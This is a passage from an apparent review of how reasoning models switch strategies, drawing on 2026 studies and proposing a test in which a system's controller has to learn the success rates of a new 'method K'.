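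MERA avoids the problem of boundaries because it uses one set of weights for both reasoning and control. Ha and colleagues compared it with a two-model setup, in which a separate model writes the control segments. MERA was 3.1 and 5.3 percentage points more accurate on two sets of problems and took less than a third of the time. They attribute this to better coordination within a unified model. But the two-model setup reproduces only the data-making stage of MERA's training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of shared weights and training.

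I would not use the number of models to decide what counts as a metacognitive controller. In the two-model system, the controller has learned to read the reasoner's traces, and there is no good reason to exclude it on the functional view. The same experiment is not evidence that the reasoner alone is a metacognitive controller.

### Switching that nobody designed

Ordinary reasoning models also change strategy, without tags or a second model. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts to solve a quadratic equation by completing the square, then switches to factoring when the algebra gets awkward. Such a change is easy to confuse with a smaller correction, so *ReasonOps* (2026) distinguishes redoing one step from abandoning the whole approach, as when a model drops one law of physics and starts again from another.

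Switching becomes more frequent on harder problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counted keywords that signal a switch in the traces of three open-weight models. From the easiest level to the hardest, the rate per 1,000 tokens rose from 1.16 to 1.81 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 1.04 to 3.00 for GLM 5.1, and from 1.45 to 3.41 for Kimi K2.6. However, keyword counts can't distinguish trying a new method from rechecking the old one, and they don't measure how well the models switch.

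*Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) works out when switching pays. Suppose a model has two approaches. It starts with approach A with probability a and with B otherwise, and they succeed with probabilities p and q. If it always switches after a failure, its next attempt succeeds more often than if it had stayed by

gain = (q − p) × [a(1 − p) − (1 − a)(1 − q)]

Suppose approach A succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and approach B with probability q = 0.6. If a model starts with A 80% of the time, switching after a failure raises its chance of success within two attempts by 0.22 compared with retrying the same approach, because most of its failures come from the worse approach. If it starts with B 80% of the time, switching lowers that chance by 0.06. A good controller therefore switches when a failure is evidence against the approach it just tried, and always switching after a failure can lower the success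 rate.

Failure can make some models less likely to change strategy. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) gave models that search for information a record of earlier searches that had found nothing useful. Eight of the nine models then switched strategy less often than when they were given a neutral record. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for a Qwen model and between 3.6 and 17.4 for the other seven. In people, we would call this the sunk-cost effect. But the Qwen model switched even less when the record described the work as someone else's, so attachment to its own effort is a poor explanation. It may have continued the pattern in its context.

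The first choice of strategy can be just as arbitrary. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that, in models distilled from R1 and other sources, starting the response with "Let" rather than "To" could determine whether the model worked straight through or backtracked. The choice depended more on such wording than on the structure of the problem. Models can also fail to choose a better strategy that is available to them. In *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), a training method that makes models explore other strategies enabled them to solve problems they had been failing, and they first solved 73% of these with a strategy other than their usual one.

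Reinforcement learning can improve these choices, within limits. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained small models on problems that suit either forward reasoning, which computes step by step, or backward reasoning, which undoes operations from a known result. A model that had seen both in its earlier training soon learned to use the right one for each problem. Models that had seen only one never learned the other, and their accuracy levelled off at about 50 to 60% on longer problems. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar limit with a puzzle whose best policy is known exactly. Training moved models towards that policy, so they switched more where it helped and less where it didn't. But when switching was rare in the data they started from, training made it even rarer.

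Training can remove a useful choice between strategies. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math at first solved some problems by writing code and others in words, but reinforcement learning moved it almost entirely to words. Accuracy rose on the benchmarks where words had worked better and fell on one where code had worked better. By contrast, *Hermes* (2026) reports that its training made the choice of strategy depend more on the problem, with the model splitting problems into parts mainly where that helped. A controller that bases its choice on the question could learn to do the same, since the question shows what kind of problem it is.

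### A new strategy and a new solver

To test whether the system's control extends beyond its training, researchers could give it a strategy it has never used and see how its choices change as results come in. Suppose the familiar method solves 60% of both geometry and algebra problems. A new one, with a neutral name such as "method K", solves 90% of geometry problems but only 20% of algebra problems. Both use the same number of tokens, and the two kinds of problem are equally common. K could be a software tool, so that researchers can set its success rates exactly. They would first make the system try K a few times on each kind of problem, since it has no reason to prefer an unknown method to one that usually works.

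| How the system chooses | Use of K on geometry | Use of K on algebra | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit from training | Never | Never | 60% |
| Changes method after every failure | 47% | 47% | About 58% |
| Keeps one success rate per method | Rare | Rare | About 60% |
| Keeps a success rate per method and kind of problem | Nearly always | Rare | About 75% |

The speed of the change is also informative. A simple learned estimate is

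estimated success = (1 + successes) / (2 + attempts)

After K succeeds on three out of three geometry problems, its estimated success rate is 0.80. One failure lowers the estimate to 0.67, and the system should stay with K. A second lowers it to 0.57, and the system should return to the old method. If K has instead succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, the system should switch back only after ten failures in a row. A system that gives up on K after the same number of failures in both cases isn't taking K's record into account.

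K's success rate might depend only on the tool, in which case any solver could learn it. In the second half of the test, the researchers replace the solver and keep the controller. Suppose the new solver uses K well on algebra and badly on geometry. The controller's choices should reverse as results come in, and should reverse sooner if it is told about the replacement, because the old record no longer applies. A record labelled as another solver's should affect its choices much less than the record of its current solver. If one model is both solver and controller, the researchers could instead change what the model knows, as in the earlier test of self-specific signals.

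None of the three designs would pass the test as built. After training, the controllers in MetaCtrl and MERA get no feedback on whether an answer was right, and the thresholds in CoT²-Meta stay fixed. CoT²-Meta moves away from partial solutions that score badly, but it starts afresh on the next problem. Language models can learn from examples in their prompt, though, so researchers could run the test on existing models by adding a list of past attempts and outcomes to the prompt.

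A system could pass by looking up the best method for each kind of problem, using only the question. Researchers can again rule this out by running the system repeatedly on the same question, if they choose geometry problems on which K sometimes stalls halfway. A controller that monitors its own work should drop K in the runs that stall and keep it in the others.
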